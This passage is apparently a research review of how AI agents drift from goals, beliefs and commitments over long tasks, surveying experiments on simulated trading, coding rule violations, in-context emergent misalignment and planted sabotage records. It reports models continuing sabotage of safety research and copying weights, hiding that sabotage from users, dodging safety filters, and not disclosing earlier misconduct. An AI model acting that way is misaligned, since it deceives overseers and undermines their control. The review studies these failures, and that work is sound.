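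Shin attributes models' failure to follow procedures they have agreed to to how they are trained. If people rate only what a model writes, agreeing to a procedure earns the same reward whether or not the model follows it. Shin's models followed an instruction to record a reason for each decision in 97% of sessions, but masked private data before analysing it in only 4%. Recorded reasons resemble the detailed, helpful writing that raters tend to prefer, but the text raters read may never show the order of two tool calls. The privacy task had no batch tool, so a tempting shortcut doesn't explain the difference.

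Shin also presents a theorem meant to show that such gaps are inevitable when training rewards only text. It proves that two models can earn the same reward and act differently, but not which of them training will produce. It also doesn't cover training that checks tool calls or their results. The models' current context clearly mattered too. In the file-reading task, removing the batch tool raised compliance from 0% to 75%, and a single correction worked in all 30 sessions where Shin tried it.

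Training text may also contribute. Someone who calls a supplier reliable will often say something consistent with that a few sentences later, so a model has many chances to learn that pattern. A document that contains a promise is less likely to show whether the person kept it. To test this explanation, researchers would need to give an agent the same choice after it had promised an act, only predicted it, or said nothing, and vary how much it could gain by doing otherwise.

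## How goals and beliefs shift over long tasks

By step 60, the purchasing agent's promise is one sentence in a record of 59 steps. The record also contains the orders the agent has placed, the e-mails it has read and its notes on them, all of which can lead it away from both its promise and the company's goal. When an agent departs from the goal people gave it over the course of a long task, this is called goal drift. Goal drift is hard to catch because, as *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out, it emerges gradually from actions that each look plausible.

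Suppose the company told the agent to buy at the lowest cost, and by step 60 it places most orders with one expensive supplier. The agent may have learned that the cheaper suppliers' parts soon break. Acting on this new information may not be drift, because the goal can stay the same while the best way to reach it changes. Or the agent may be responding to pressure from its environment, such as a dozen e-mails from the supplier about the prestige of its brand. Or it may be imitating its own past actions, having ordered from this supplier ten times for reasons that no longer apply. The orders would look the same in all three cases, so finding the cause requires changing one part of the record at a time.

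An agent can also lose its goal because the context no longer contains it, for example after compaction. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (Arjmandi, 2026) calls this commitment drift. In the two of three runs where it could be measured, removing the external store that held a game-playing agent's plan raised the rate at which the agent abandoned the plan from 0% to 100%. But the score compared the agent's moves with a plan that software computed in the background and never showed the agent, so the agent could hardly have followed it.

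### A simulated stock trader

Most work on goal drift starts from an experiment that Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) described in *Technical Report* and later published as *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*. The agent manages a portfolio for a fictional firm. Its system prompt gives it one goal, either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in, and each stock serves only one of these goals. In each time step, which represents a quarter, the agent receives a budget, reads news and e-mails, and trades.

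The main drift score compares a run with a baseline in which nobody puts the agent under pressure:

GD = φ_b − φ_e

Here φ is the share of the available budget that the agent invests in stocks that serve its goal, in the baseline (b) or the evaluation (e). If the share falls from 80% to 60%, the score is 0.2. Negative differences count as zero, so random variation alone can produce a small positive average. A second score measures drift through inaction, which occurs when an agent that should have changed goals fails to sell the stocks it bought for its old goal.

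Arike and colleagues first put pressure on the agent without telling it to change its goal. Stakeholders complained about the fund's strategy, and news articles praised its competitors. When the prompt only stated the goal, the four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93 if the goal was profit and between 0.25 and 0.37 if it was low emissions. Adding a reminder that this was the agent's "one and only goal" significantly reduced drift in every model.

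In a harder test, the agent first had to pursue the other goal for up to 64 quarters, as a step towards its real one, then notice that it had met a target and switch back. In 240 runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with trading tools never bought the wrong stocks after the switch. Its only lapse was a slight failure to sell old ones in the hardest conditions, and Arike and colleagues report that it adhered to its goal nearly perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters. But Claude's record depended on the prompt. All the goal-switching runs included the reminder, and without it the same model had a drift score above 0.9 under pressure to give up profit.

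Arike and colleagues then tested whether distance from the system prompt was enough to cause drift. They replaced the first phase with one user message of the same length that repeated a single token, and drift fell substantially in nearly every case. Length doesn't seem to explain breakdowns in even longer tasks either. According to *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, agents running a simulated vending-machine business sometimes went into a "meltdown", but these meltdowns showed no clear correlation with the context window filling up.

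To test imitation, Arike and colleagues kept the user messages and replaced the agent's turns with a sentence of random strings. Drift scores rose with the number of nonsense turns, and the models that had drifted most in the original test tended to be the most affected. They call this evidence only suggestive, because most of the correlations were not statistically significant. An agent that copies nonsense also stops trading, which counts as drift in the score even though the agent has adopted no other goal. The test does show that an agent can imitate its earlier turns without having committed to anything in them, since random strings contain no commitments.

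### Taking over a drifting record

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with newer models, including versions that reason at length before they answer. Under direct pressure to give up profit, all seven newer versions showed essentially no drift over 30 steps, while GPT-4o-mini drifted. The researchers then had each newer model continue the same 30-step record, in which GPT-4o-mini had moved towards green stocks, for ten more steps as if the earlier turns were its own.

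They scored the portfolio at each step instead of adding up past trades:

GD_t = 0.5 − 0.5 × (S − M) / T

S is the money in stocks that serve the goal, M is the money in stocks that don't, and T is the total budget. A score of 0 means all the money is in stocks that serve the goal, and a score of 1 means it is all in stocks that don't. A model that takes over a bad portfolio can therefore bring the score back to 0 by selling it.

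Only two of the seven models recovered consistently. Qwen3-235B and the standard Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly made the drift worse from the moment they took over. The reasoning versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash usually identified the correct goal but struggled to act on it. The table shows which models consistently returned to the assigned goal in this test and three others.

| Model | GPT-4o-mini's record under pressure | Its record with a 16-step first phase | Its record with a 32-step first phase | Model's own record, goal reversed |
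|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5-mini | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (reasoning) | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | No | No | No | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (reasoning) | No | No | No | Mostly |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | No | No | No | No |
| Qwen3-235B | No | No | No | No |

In the two middle columns, GPT-4o-mini had pursued low emissions as a temporary goal and then had ten steps to return to profit before the newer model took over. In the last column, each model pursued profit for 15 steps. The researchers then rewrote the system prompt to require low emissions, without announcing the change. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept maximising profit. In one run, the reasoning version of Claude wrote "I've been doing the complete opposite of my mandate!" and changed course.

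Past actions can therefore change what an agent does even if it never promised anything, since the same models had resisted 30 steps of pressure when their own record was clean. But the record also included messages that the simulation sent once GPT-4o-mini began to drift. These praised the new direction, so a model that read them might reasonably have inferred that the firm had changed its priorities.

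After the 32-step phase, most of the newer models put new money into profitable companies but didn't sell the green stocks they already held. In one run, Qwen3-235B wrote that it had "no explicit sell orders". Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the prompt included an instruction to reallocate existing investments too. That is fair, but the behavior looks more like reluctance to undo a purchase than commitment to the goal behind it. Giving a model the same portfolio with no record of earlier steps would distinguish between these explanations.

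The experiments also don't establish that a model follows its own past behavior more closely than another model's. The standard Gemini 2.5 Flash dropped its own 15-step strategy as soon as the prompt changed, but it continued the drift in GPT-4o-mini's record. The two tests also differed in length, in the goal, and in whether the record included behavior that went against the instructions.

Obedience to the system prompt didn't predict resistance to inherited drift. When a user message directly contradicted the system prompt, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system prompt in every run. Qwen3-235B came next, although it was among the models most prone to inherit drift. Inherited drift also depended on the setting. In a simulated emergency room, where the agent had to place insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, only Qwen3-235B kept a notable amount of drift after taking over a record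 produced under pressure. Menon and colleagues suspect that sorting a queue is an easier task. The agent can also reorder the whole queue at any step, so past decisions have less lasting effect.

### Copying errors and avoiding repetition

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, ran a simpler experiment with no inherited portfolio or praise. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word and had them keep a running total as new words arrived. They rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong. Accuracy at turn 100 fell as that share rose. The score checked only whether the model had added the latest number correctly, so errors already in the total didn't lower the score.

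Larger models handled long contexts better but still copied earlier errors. Qwen3's reasoning versions didn't copy them, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers, and the program had removed the reasoning from earlier turns, which may have helped. Reasoning protected the stock-trading agent less completely, perhaps because an agent has to check its earlier trades to know what it owns.

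Evidence on newer models is less direct. In *PlanBench-XL* (2026), a test of long tasks with many tools, the most common type of planning failure was one in which the model made useful progress, then took a wrong turn and never recovered. This type accounted for 72.4% of failures for GPT-5.4 and 71.3% for Gemini-3.5-Flash. These percentages exclude runs that recovered and succeeded, so they don't show how often a wrong turn leads to failure.

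An agent's record of its own action can also make it less likely to repeat that action. *DeLoop* (2026) examined points at which Qwen3-8B was stuck in a loop. When the context contained only a note that the model had proposed an action, the model issued that action in 73.9% of completions. Adding what the action would return lowered the rate to 29.0%, and including the full record of carrying it out lowered the rate to 16.5%. Deleting that record raised the rate back to 53.3%.

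An agent can infer from a completed action that a step is finished. A purchasing agent that has e-mailed a supplier for a quote should therefore be less likely to send the same e-mail again. But if it has skipped getting a second quote on five orders, it could be more likely to skip it on a sixth.

### Instructions that conflict with trained values

*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) tested instructions that conflict with values a model probably acquired in training, whereas the stock trader's two goals were both things a firm might want. GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 each handled 12 programming requests in a small codebase. A file included in the system prompt set one rule, and in some runs comments in the code contained arguments against it. The researchers ran every condition ten times and also tested the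 opposite rule.

One rule told the agent to send out user records without anonymising them. GPT-5 mini never broke it without hostile comments but almost always did with them. Haiku 4.5 also drifted strongly towards privacy. A second rule told the agent to write passwords directly into the code, and both models increasingly broke it when comments called this insecure. A third rule favoured speed over rechecking a user's login. GPT-5 mini's violation rate for this rule reached 100% by the ninth request, while Haiku 4.5 rarely broke it.

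When the rules instead required privacy or security, these two models mostly followed them despite comments in favour of usefulness, convenience or speed, so they drifted mainly towards privacy and security. Grok Code Fast 1's clearest deliberate drift, by contrast, was away from privacy, and it openly told the user that it was exporting records without anonymising them.

Saebo and colleagues interpret the asymmetry as a sign of which values a model holds more strongly. This interpretation assumes the comments were about equally persuasive in both directions, which is hard to guarantee. Some violations may also have been mistakes. GPT-5 mini and Grok Code Fast 1 increasingly broke the password rule even without hostile comments, but another model that reviewed their work found no sign that they had planned to break it.

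The comments also make it hard to distinguish information from pressure. The mildest was a tip from a fellow developer, while the most severe was a notice that auditors had flagged the unprotected data and that sending it was now forbidden. If that notice is genuine, most employers would want the agent to stop. But anyone who can edit the code could have written it, and the agent has no way to check.

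Violations tended to increase over the 12 requests, especially under pressure. By the later requests, the agent had read more hostile comments and had also broken the rule more often, and the experiment didn't vary these separately. Replacing the earlier violations with compliant code would show how much of the increase came from the agent imitating its own violations.

### Beliefs after debate and reading

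An agent can keep its goal and still act differently because its beliefs have changed. To measure such changes, Geng and colleagues asked models a question, had them debate or read, and then asked it again. The debates covered 30 moral dilemmas and 30 requests that raised safety concerns, many of them chosen because models disagreed about them. The readings were long political texts, half conservative and half progressive, and the questions covered issues such as gun control and abortion.

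After ten rounds of discussion, GPT-5 changed its stated position in 54.7% of cases. Grok-4 changed its position on political issues in 27.2% of cases after reading what the paper's abstract describes as texts from the opposing side. The researchers also measured behaviour by having a model choose an action or a tool that implied a position.

| Model | Stated belief after debate | Behaviour after debate | Stated belief after reading | Behaviour after reading |
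|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 40.6% | 13.5% | 10.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9% | 40.0% | 18.4% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44.4% | 23.9% | 12.2% | 9.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 17.8% | 6.7% | 15.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Not tested | Not tested | 13.0% | 25.6% |
| Grok-4 | Not tested | Not tested | 27.2% | 23.3% |

Geng and colleagues conclude that behaviour broadly follows stated belief, but the two sometimes diverge quite widely. After debate, Claude Sonnet 4's actions shifted far more often than its stated positions, while DeepSeek-V3.1's actions shifted far less often. Even where beliefs and actions shifted about equally often, they may have shifted on different questions. In longer tests of one-sided persuasion, stated beliefs changed mostly in the early rounds, while behaviour kept changing as the conversation got longer. Someone who checked only an agent's opinions might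 miss a later change in its actions.

These percentages include answers that would have changed if the researchers had just asked the same question twice. Chance is a less likely explanation for the change in GPT-5's average rating, which moved 29.2 points on a 100-point scale, away from the side it had started on. GPT-5 had also spent ten rounds arguing for one side. If that was the side it started on, it moved away from a position it had been defending.

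### Telling learning from drift

People would want a model to change its mind after a good argument, but some of Geng and colleagues' results suggest that arguments weren't the only cause of the shifts they measured. When another model tried to persuade GPT-5 with relevant facts, GPT-5's stated position shifted in 72.7% of cases. When the other model appealed to the views of high-status people, the position shifted in 64.4%. That difference is small, given that facts should matter much more than endorsements, although the endorsements may have come with arguments of their own.

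The researchers also removed the sentences most closely related to each question from some of the political texts. Grok-4's position shifted in 90% of cases with the full conservative texts, and still shifted in 83% to 90% with up to 200 relevant sentences redacted. Geng and colleagues infer that a text's broader framing drives the change more than specific information does. But the 50 most relevant sentences alone also produced a shift in 90% of cases, so for this model and these texts, either the relevant sentences or the remaining text was enough. The researchers selected sentences by how similar their meaning was to the question, and they acknowledge that this doesn't fully capture how relevant a sentence's information is.

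A more general test, from probability theory, is whether an agent's present belief equals the average of its possible later beliefs, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is. Statisticians call this the martingale property. If the agent expects new evidence to make it more confident on average, it should be more confident already. Suppose the purchasing agent thinks there is a 70% chance that a supplier is reliable, and is about to read a report on it. A good report would raise this estimate to 90% and a bad one would lower it to 30%. If the agent's estimates are coherent, it must expect a good report with a probability of two thirds, because 2/3 × 90% + 1/3 × 30% = 70%.

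*Martingale Score* (2025) uses this property to measure entrenchment, the tendency to move further in the direction one already leans, whatever the evidence. The test compares many changes of belief with the beliefs that preceded them:

Δb = β₀ + β₁b + ε

Here b is the earlier belief, Δb is the change that follows, and ε is the part of that change that b doesn't predict. For a rational agent, β₁ is zero. A positive β₁ means entrenchment, and *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) interprets a negative β₁ as over-reaction.

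By this standard, GPT-5's average move of 29 points away from its starting side looks like over-reaction, because anyone who knew where it started could have predicted the direction. But the standard fits debates imperfectly, because a rating of a moral dilemma isn't the probability of something that later turns out true or false. Noise also distorts the slope, since an answer that is too high by chance tends to come down when the experimenter asks again.

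The property is easier to apply to an agent's own words. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) requires that a model's beliefs not shift systematically over a series of answers given with no outside evidence in between. Likewise, a trader learns nothing new about how fast a company will grow by buying its stock, so a model has no new reason for confidence in a stock merely because its record shows that it bought some. An exception is when software has deleted old tool results, because a past purchase may then be the only remaining evidence that there was a good reason for it.

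Agents also fail to learn when they should. In *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, Ye (2026) gave agents several groups of interchangeable scheduling tools and changed which group worked without warning. When a group that had never worked before became the reliable one, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite left it out in 57% of turns and GPT-5.5 in 13%. When the reliable group stayed the same, the figures were 19% and 2%. An instruction to switch tools after a failure eliminated the problem in GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro but helped the other two models tested little or not at all.

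A low drift score can therefore come from an agent that holds its goal well or from one that ignores what it reads. To tell these apart, an experimenter could change the facts, for instance by making the expensive supplier's parts break too, while keeping the purchasing agent's past orders the same. In a second set of runs, the experimenter could keep the facts the same and change the past orders to a different supplier. An agent that learns from evidence should change its next order in the first set but not in the second, unless the old orders carry information found nowhere else.

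## When a model continues misconduct already in its context

If the purchasing agent split an order at step 40 to avoid getting a second quote, it might do the same with the next large purchase. It might also start misbehaving in other ways, such as falsely telling the manager that a rival supplier is out of stock. The false claim would be harder to catch, because someone who found the split orders would have no particular reason to check what the agent said about stock.

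In emergent misalignment, a model that has learned from narrow examples of bad conduct also behaves badly on unrelated subjects. Researchers first produced it by fine-tuning models on examples such as insecure code, and have since looked for it in models given such examples only in context.

### Bad advice that spreads to other subjects

In *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning*, Afonin, Andriianov and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models from Google, Moonshot AI, Alibaba and xAI. Each prompt contained 16 questions with harmful answers from a single field, which was medicine, finance or extreme sports. One answer told a parent to put a child's education savings into cryptocurrency. The researchers then asked open-ended questions from a set of 48, leaving out any that touched on the field of the examples. GPT-4o graded the replies, and a reply counted as misaligned only if it was also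 coherent.

Without the examples, the models gave almost no misaligned answers. With them, the average rate was 21.4% for Gemini 3 Pro, 10% to 13% for three other Gemini models and 6.4% for two Grok models. None of the Kimi and Qwen models exceeded 1.6%, and two of the Qwen models stayed at zero.

Harmless examples could also lead to misaligned answers. When Afonin and colleagues used 16 common misconceptions, such as the claim that London gets much more rain than New York, Gemini 3 Pro gave misaligned answers 24.2% of the time, and eight of the nine models tested gave some. After reading only two false statements, one about bulls and the colour red and the other about how little of their brain people use, Gemini 3 Pro advised someone who needed money quickly to gamble their savings.

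The model's character may change less here than the word "misalignment" suggests. Someone who read 16 wrong answers followed by a blank space might reasonably conclude that the task was to write another wrong answer, and dangerous advice is one kind of wrong answer. The models' written reasoning somewhat supports this reading. In a sample of 264 pieces of reasoning, 67% mentioned harm, danger or recklessness. When an untrained diver asked Gemini 3 Pro what could go wrong in the ocean, the model wrote in its reasoning that safety warnings "would break the pattern", then replied that nothing bad would happen.

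Afonin and colleagues propose that such answers come from a conflict between what a model learned about safety and its tendency to follow the context. If so, telling the model which to prioritise should change how often it gives these answers. They tested this by adding a short instruction at the start of the prompt that contained the misconceptions.

| Model | No instruction | Told to prioritise safety | Told to prioritise the context |
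|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 24.2% | 1.2% | 41.2% |
| Grok 4 | 7.7% | 4.1% | 7.3% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 3.8% | 0% | 7.5% |
| Qwen3 Next 80B Thinking | 3.4% | 0% | 15.1% |

The instruction about safety lowered the rate in all four models, but it would probably do so whatever had caused the bad answers. The increases in the last column are more informative about the cause, since the instruction used there doesn't mention harm. They appeared in three models but not in Grok 4.

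Reasoning before answering didn't protect the models. The rate was higher with reasoning, at 4.5% versus 1.8% in Grok 4.1 Fast and 15.9% versus 12.8% in Gemini 3 Flash, although both differences could be due to chance. In Sinha and colleagues' running-total task, by contrast, reasoning stopped Qwen3 from copying its earlier errors. That task had one correct answer, which the model could work out afresh. Here, by reasoning about the prompt, a model could notice the pattern more clearly and decide to follow it.

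All the examples were in a single user message, which ended with an empty slot for the next response. Nothing identified the harmful answers as the model's own, so they were not commitments in the sense used here.

### The same harmful answers in different frames

A prompt like this exposes the model to harmful text, and its empty slot cues the model to write more of the same. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separated these effects by keeping the harmful answers the same and changing how the prompt presented them.

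The main experiment gave Gemini 3.1 Pro harmful financial or sports advice, using ten sets of eight answers for each field. When the answers appeared as examples of an assistant's responses, the model gave misaligned replies to 30.6% of the test questions after financial advice and 32.3% after sports advice. When the same answers appeared as excerpts from documents to consult, both rates were below 1%. The gap was almost as large on 35 questions unrelated to money, physical danger, health or crime.

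Liu and colleagues presented the same eight financial answers in eight ways to find out which part of the presentation mattered. They collected 128 replies for each version.

| How the prompt presented the eight harmful answers | Misaligned replies |
|---|---|
| Documents | 0% |
| Documents without a heading | 0% |
| Questions and answers labelled as negative examples | 0% |
| Questions and answers labelled as other people's cases | 0.8% |
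| Log of an assistant's responses | 3.9% |
| Questions and answers with an empty slot for the next answer | 37.5% |
| Log of an assistant's responses, with an instruction to imitate them | 52.3% |
| Documents, with an instruction to imitate them | 68.0% |

In a companion experiment, Liu and colleagues replaced the harmful documents with sensible advice of about the same length. When told to imitate these documents, the model gave no misaligned replies. The misaligned replies therefore required both the harmful text and an instruction to imitate it.

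The model did not behave badly after reading the plain documents, which contained the same harmful advice, so exposure alone was not enough to change its conduct. Its conduct depended on whether the prompt presented the advice as information or as a pattern for its own next reply. The purchasing agent's sentence at step 3 is likewise meant to guide its later conduct, while a supplier's brochure recommending second quotes is only something it has read. The experiment shows that this difference can matter a great deal even when the wording is identical.

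The experiment gives much less support to the idea that a model behaves badly because it has behaved badly before. Nearly all of the increase in misaligned replies came from the invitation. Without it, the model gave only five misaligned replies out of 128 when shown the log, which attributed the harmful answers to an assistant, and none when shown the documents. The highest rate came from combining the invitation with documents that nobody had presented as the model's own work.

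The log was still part of a user message. In another experiment, Liu and colleagues put the harmful answers in genuine assistant turns or in a tool's output, which is closer to an agent's real record. Without an instruction to continue, Gemini and Grok 4.1 gave misaligned replies in at most 4.8% of cases. With that instruction, Gemini's rate rose by about 45 percentage points whether the answers were in its own turns or in the tool's output. Grok's rate reached 35.2% for finance and 19.0% for sports when the answers were in its own turns, but stayed below 2% when they came from a tool.

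Grok's results are the best evidence in this study that ownership matters, since the same invitation had a large effect only when the text was presented as the model's own. But Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a history of tool calls also has a different structure from a conversation, which may account for some of the gap.

They also point out that ordinary obedience could explain the main pattern. An obedient model will give harmful or sensible advice depending on which it is told to imitate. On this explanation, the rise from 3.9% to 52.3% reflects how the model follows instructions more than how its past conduct affects it. The purchasing agent's manager is unlikely to ask it to copy the attitude behind the split orders, but she might write "carry on as before" without knowing about them.

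GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showed no difference between examples and documents, and Kimi K2.5 showed a weak one. Even in Gemini, a system message that marked the harmful text as untrusted evidence reduced the rate of misaligned replies from between 40% and 56% to zero, with 105 replies in each of four tests. The true rates may be higher than reported in runs that invited the model to continue. A human rater checked 80 replies, many of them chosen because they were hard to judge, and found 20 misaligned ones that the grading model had missed, all from those runs.

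### Agents that take over a record of sabotage

In these experiments the models only gave advice, whereas an agent can act on the misconduct in its context. *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, by Kirk, Souly and colleagues, studies such cases. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, published it in April 2026. The study tested four Claude models as research agents in an imagined AI company, using 297 scenarios. The agents worked on tasks such as changing a future model's behaviour, and in some scenarios the research threatened the continued operation of the model under test.

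The researchers first gave the models opportunities to sabotage the work without suggesting it. None did. A grading model flagged a few runs, but UK AISI reviewed them by hand and attributed the flags to grader errors.

In the continuation evaluation, a separate model wrote realistic records of an agent that had begun to sabotage safety research, including the agent's reasoning about it. The researchers cut these records off at various points and gave them to each tested model as its own task history. They then checked whether the model actively continued the sabotage or pointed out and corrected the problem. Claude Mythos Preview continued in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and a pre-release version of Opus 4.7 in none.

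None of these models began sabotage unprompted, so something in the records probably led three of them to continue it. They may have continued because a half-finished change to research code looked like part of the job, not because the records suggested they had started the sabotage themselves. Measuring the effect of apparent ownership would require more runs that attribute the same record to someone else.

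Mythos Preview also tended to hide what it was doing. UK AISI compared the model's reasoning with what it told its users in cases where the record included reasoning about sabotage and the model continued the sabotage. The two conflicted in 65% of these cases for Mythos Preview and in 5% to 8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The researchers don't know why.

Wang and colleagues report an earlier continuation test that covered a wider range of models and misconduct. It used 500 artificial records of agent misconduct, such as copying a model's weights out of a company or accessing data without permission. One model wrote each record, and another checked whether it looked realistic and sent it back for revision if not. The researchers cut each record just before one of the last messages that showed misconduct and graded a single response from the tested model.

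GPT-5.2 avoided further misconduct in about 94% of cases, Claude Haiku 4.5 in about 92%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 76% and the much older Claude 3 Haiku in 58%. Sonnet 4.5 thus continued misbehaving in about a quarter of cases. That figure isn't comparable with the rate Kirk and colleagues found in its successor, which was several times lower, because the two tests used different records, cut them at different points and defined continuing differently.

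Models that stopped the misconduct often did not mention that it had happened. Claude Opus 4.5 acknowledged it in about 48% of cases, and most models did so in fewer than 10%. A purchasing agent that behaved like this would get the second quote at step 60 but not tell the manager about the split orders from step 40.

Wang and colleagues also cite a finding from Anthropic's 2025 tests of Claude Opus 4. Once the model believed it had begun copying itself out of the company's systems, it would generally continue. Anthropic described this as too much deference to a user, where the "user" was an earlier instance of the model. On that account, the model treated its own past actions much like instructions. This is close to the idea that a promise acts as an instruction an agent gives itself, and training a model to be helpful could strengthen this tendency.

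How much these rates matter in practice depends partly on how often an agent's record contains misconduct. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, the model occasionally tried to get around safety filters or network restrictions during internal use at the company, and more rarely tried to gain illegitimate access to a service. These attempts occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the responses Anthropic monitored, and they served the user's task rather than a goal of the model's own.

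Such records resemble the purchasing agent's split orders more than a plot against safety research. A model could continue them more readily, because a shortcut that helped the user is less obviously wrong than sabotage. The 7% figure for Mythos Preview may therefore be a poor guide to how often a model would continue the kind of misconduct that actually occurs.

### Whether the model recognises the record as foreign

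A model that realises someone else wrote the record has no reason to treat the misconduct as its own, so it may correct or report the earlier actions more readily than if it had carried them out itself.

Wang and colleagues measured this kind of prefill awareness with harmless questions, such as whether the model prefers indie games or blockbusters. For each model, they kept only questions it answered the same way in seven wordings. They then inserted text favouring the other option, let the model continue, and asked whether it had written all of its earlier text. Claude Opus 4.5 never disowned unaltered text, and it recognised the insertion in 34% of cases with doctored reasoning, 35% with a doctored opening and 9% with a whole invented turn.

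The invented turn most resembles a promise planted at step 3, and it was the hardest for Opus 4.5 to recognise. Detection rates also depended on the prompt and how the insertions were written. With the most effective prompting, Opus 4.5 detected 95% of the doctored reasoning. When the writer of the insertions could imitate samples of Opus 4.5's answers, Opus 4.5 detected 6% of the doctored reasoning and none of the other two forms.

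A model can also depart from a planted answer without recognising that it was planted. In 28% of cases with an invented turn, Opus 4.5 moved away from the planted preference but still said the text was its own. Wang and colleagues found a larger gap between resistance and detection on questions about morality and seeking power. With doctored reasoning, Opus 4.5 resisted the planted position in 87% of these cases, compared with 49% on the harmless questions, but its ability to detect the insertion fell almost to chance.

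In one of these cases, the planted answer was that it is wrong to wake a niece for school. Opus 4.5 reversed the answer and treated it as its own mistake, writing that its first response had been "overthinking it". A model that stops misconduct in an evaluation may likewise do so because its weights strongly favour acceptable conduct, whether or not it can identify where the record came from.

For records of misconduct, Opus 4.5 denied having written the earlier turns in 88% of cases. The test had no control, so this rate doesn't establish that the model can detect turns it didn't write. A model that denied all misconduct would score 100%. Researchers can't easily obtain records in which Opus 4.5 really did commit such acts, so they can't tell how often it would falsely deny them.

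Results on ordinary programming tasks suggest that such denials can be unreliable. Claude Opus 4.6 denied having done most of its own successful work. When Gemini 2.5 Pro was shown a successful repair by a Claude model, it claimed to "remember the whole thinking process". GPT-5.2 and the Gemini models were generally more likely to claim work as their own if it had succeeded, so their answers depended partly on whether the work was good.

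Models also seldom say unprompted that an earlier turn wasn't theirs. When Wang and colleagues replaced turns in ordinary conversations and asked 14 models to continue, only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever said so, and only rarely. Kirk and colleagues found little prefill awareness in any of the four models they tested for sabotage.

If a model does recognise a planted record and stops for that reason, the evaluation will understate how often it would continue misconduct it had really begun. A simple calculation gives an idea of the size of this bias. Let d be the share of records a model recognises as foreign, and suppose that it never continues those. If it continues the others at a rate g, the evaluation will measure

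m = (1 − d) × g

For Mythos Preview, m is 7%. If it recognised 9% of the records (d), g would be 7.7%. At 35%, g would be 10.8%, and at 88% it would be 58%. These values of d come from tests of Opus 4.5 on other texts, so they only illustrate how sensitive g could be to d. Since Kirk and colleagues found little awareness, the smaller corrections are more plausible. The calculation also assumes that recognition always stops a model, but in 28% of cases with a doctored opening, Opus 4.5 recognised the insertion and continued in the same direction anyway.

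The zero for Opus 4.7 is also hard to interpret because a model that suspects it is in a test may behave better than it otherwise would. The pre-release version of Opus 4.7 mentioned such suspicions unprompted notably often, and all four models could reliably tell the scenarios from real use when asked. The zero could therefore mean that Opus 4.7 reliably abandons sabotage, or that it does so only when it suspects a test.

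### Playing the part of a saboteur

The evaluation could also be biased in the opposite direction, overstating the danger. The record describes an agent secretly sabotaging research, and a model might continue it as it would continue a story, but never sabotage research it believed was real.

Several results fit this explanation. In its reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro treated harmful advice as the next item in a pattern, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave such advice mainly when the prompt invited it. Role-play could also explain why Mythos Preview sometimes hid its sabotage, since the character in the record would want to hide it. But Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 continued from similar records and rarely hid anything, so the records alone didn't determine whether a model hid its actions.

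Even if the agent is role-playing, the damage may be just as real. If the purchasing agent splits another order because the buyer in its record would do so, the supplier still receives two orders and the company still loses its second quote. But role-play would change what else the agent might do. An agent committed to a course of action has a reason to take the steps that complete it, whereas one playing a dishonest buyer might do anything such a buyer would do.

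Researchers could therefore separate the two explanations by giving the purchasing agent a record that contains the split orders, then letting it discover that a supplier has refunded the company too much. Keeping quiet about the refund would fit a dishonest character but wouldn't help the agent avoid second quotes. If the record made the agent more likely to keep quiet, that would favour role-play. If it only made the agent more likely to split the next order, commitment to a practice would be the better explanation, though simple copying could produce the same result. The studies of harmful advice found the broader pattern in some models, but they measured what the models wrote. Kirk and colleagues measured actions, but they tested only whether the models continued the sabotage they had taken over.

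## How a change in context differs from training

Narrow examples of bad conduct can lead a model to broad misconduct whether they are in its training data or its context, so reading a text may be a kind of training. The best support for this idea is a proof in *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) that reading a text can have exactly the same effect on a model's output as leaving the text out and changing the weights.

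### A weight change that replaces a text

Most language models are transformers, which are stacks of similar blocks. In each block, an attention layer collects information from earlier tokens and produces a vector (a list of numbers) for the current token. A feed-forward network then multiplies that vector by a matrix of weights, W, and processes the result further. In the simplest version of the proof, the context affects this network only by changing the vector.

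Call the vector a when a certain piece of text is missing from the context, and a + δ when it is present. With the text, the network calculates W(a + δ). Dherin and colleagues looked for a change in the weights, ΔW, that gives the same result without the text:

(W + ΔW)a = W(a + δ)

Many matrices would do this. The smallest, measured by the sum of its squared entries, is

ΔW = (Wδ)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

Here aᵀ is a written as a row, and ‖a‖² is the sum of the squared entries of a. Multiplying ΔW by a gives Wδ, exactly what the missing text would have added. The change has rank one, meaning it is the product of one column and one row.

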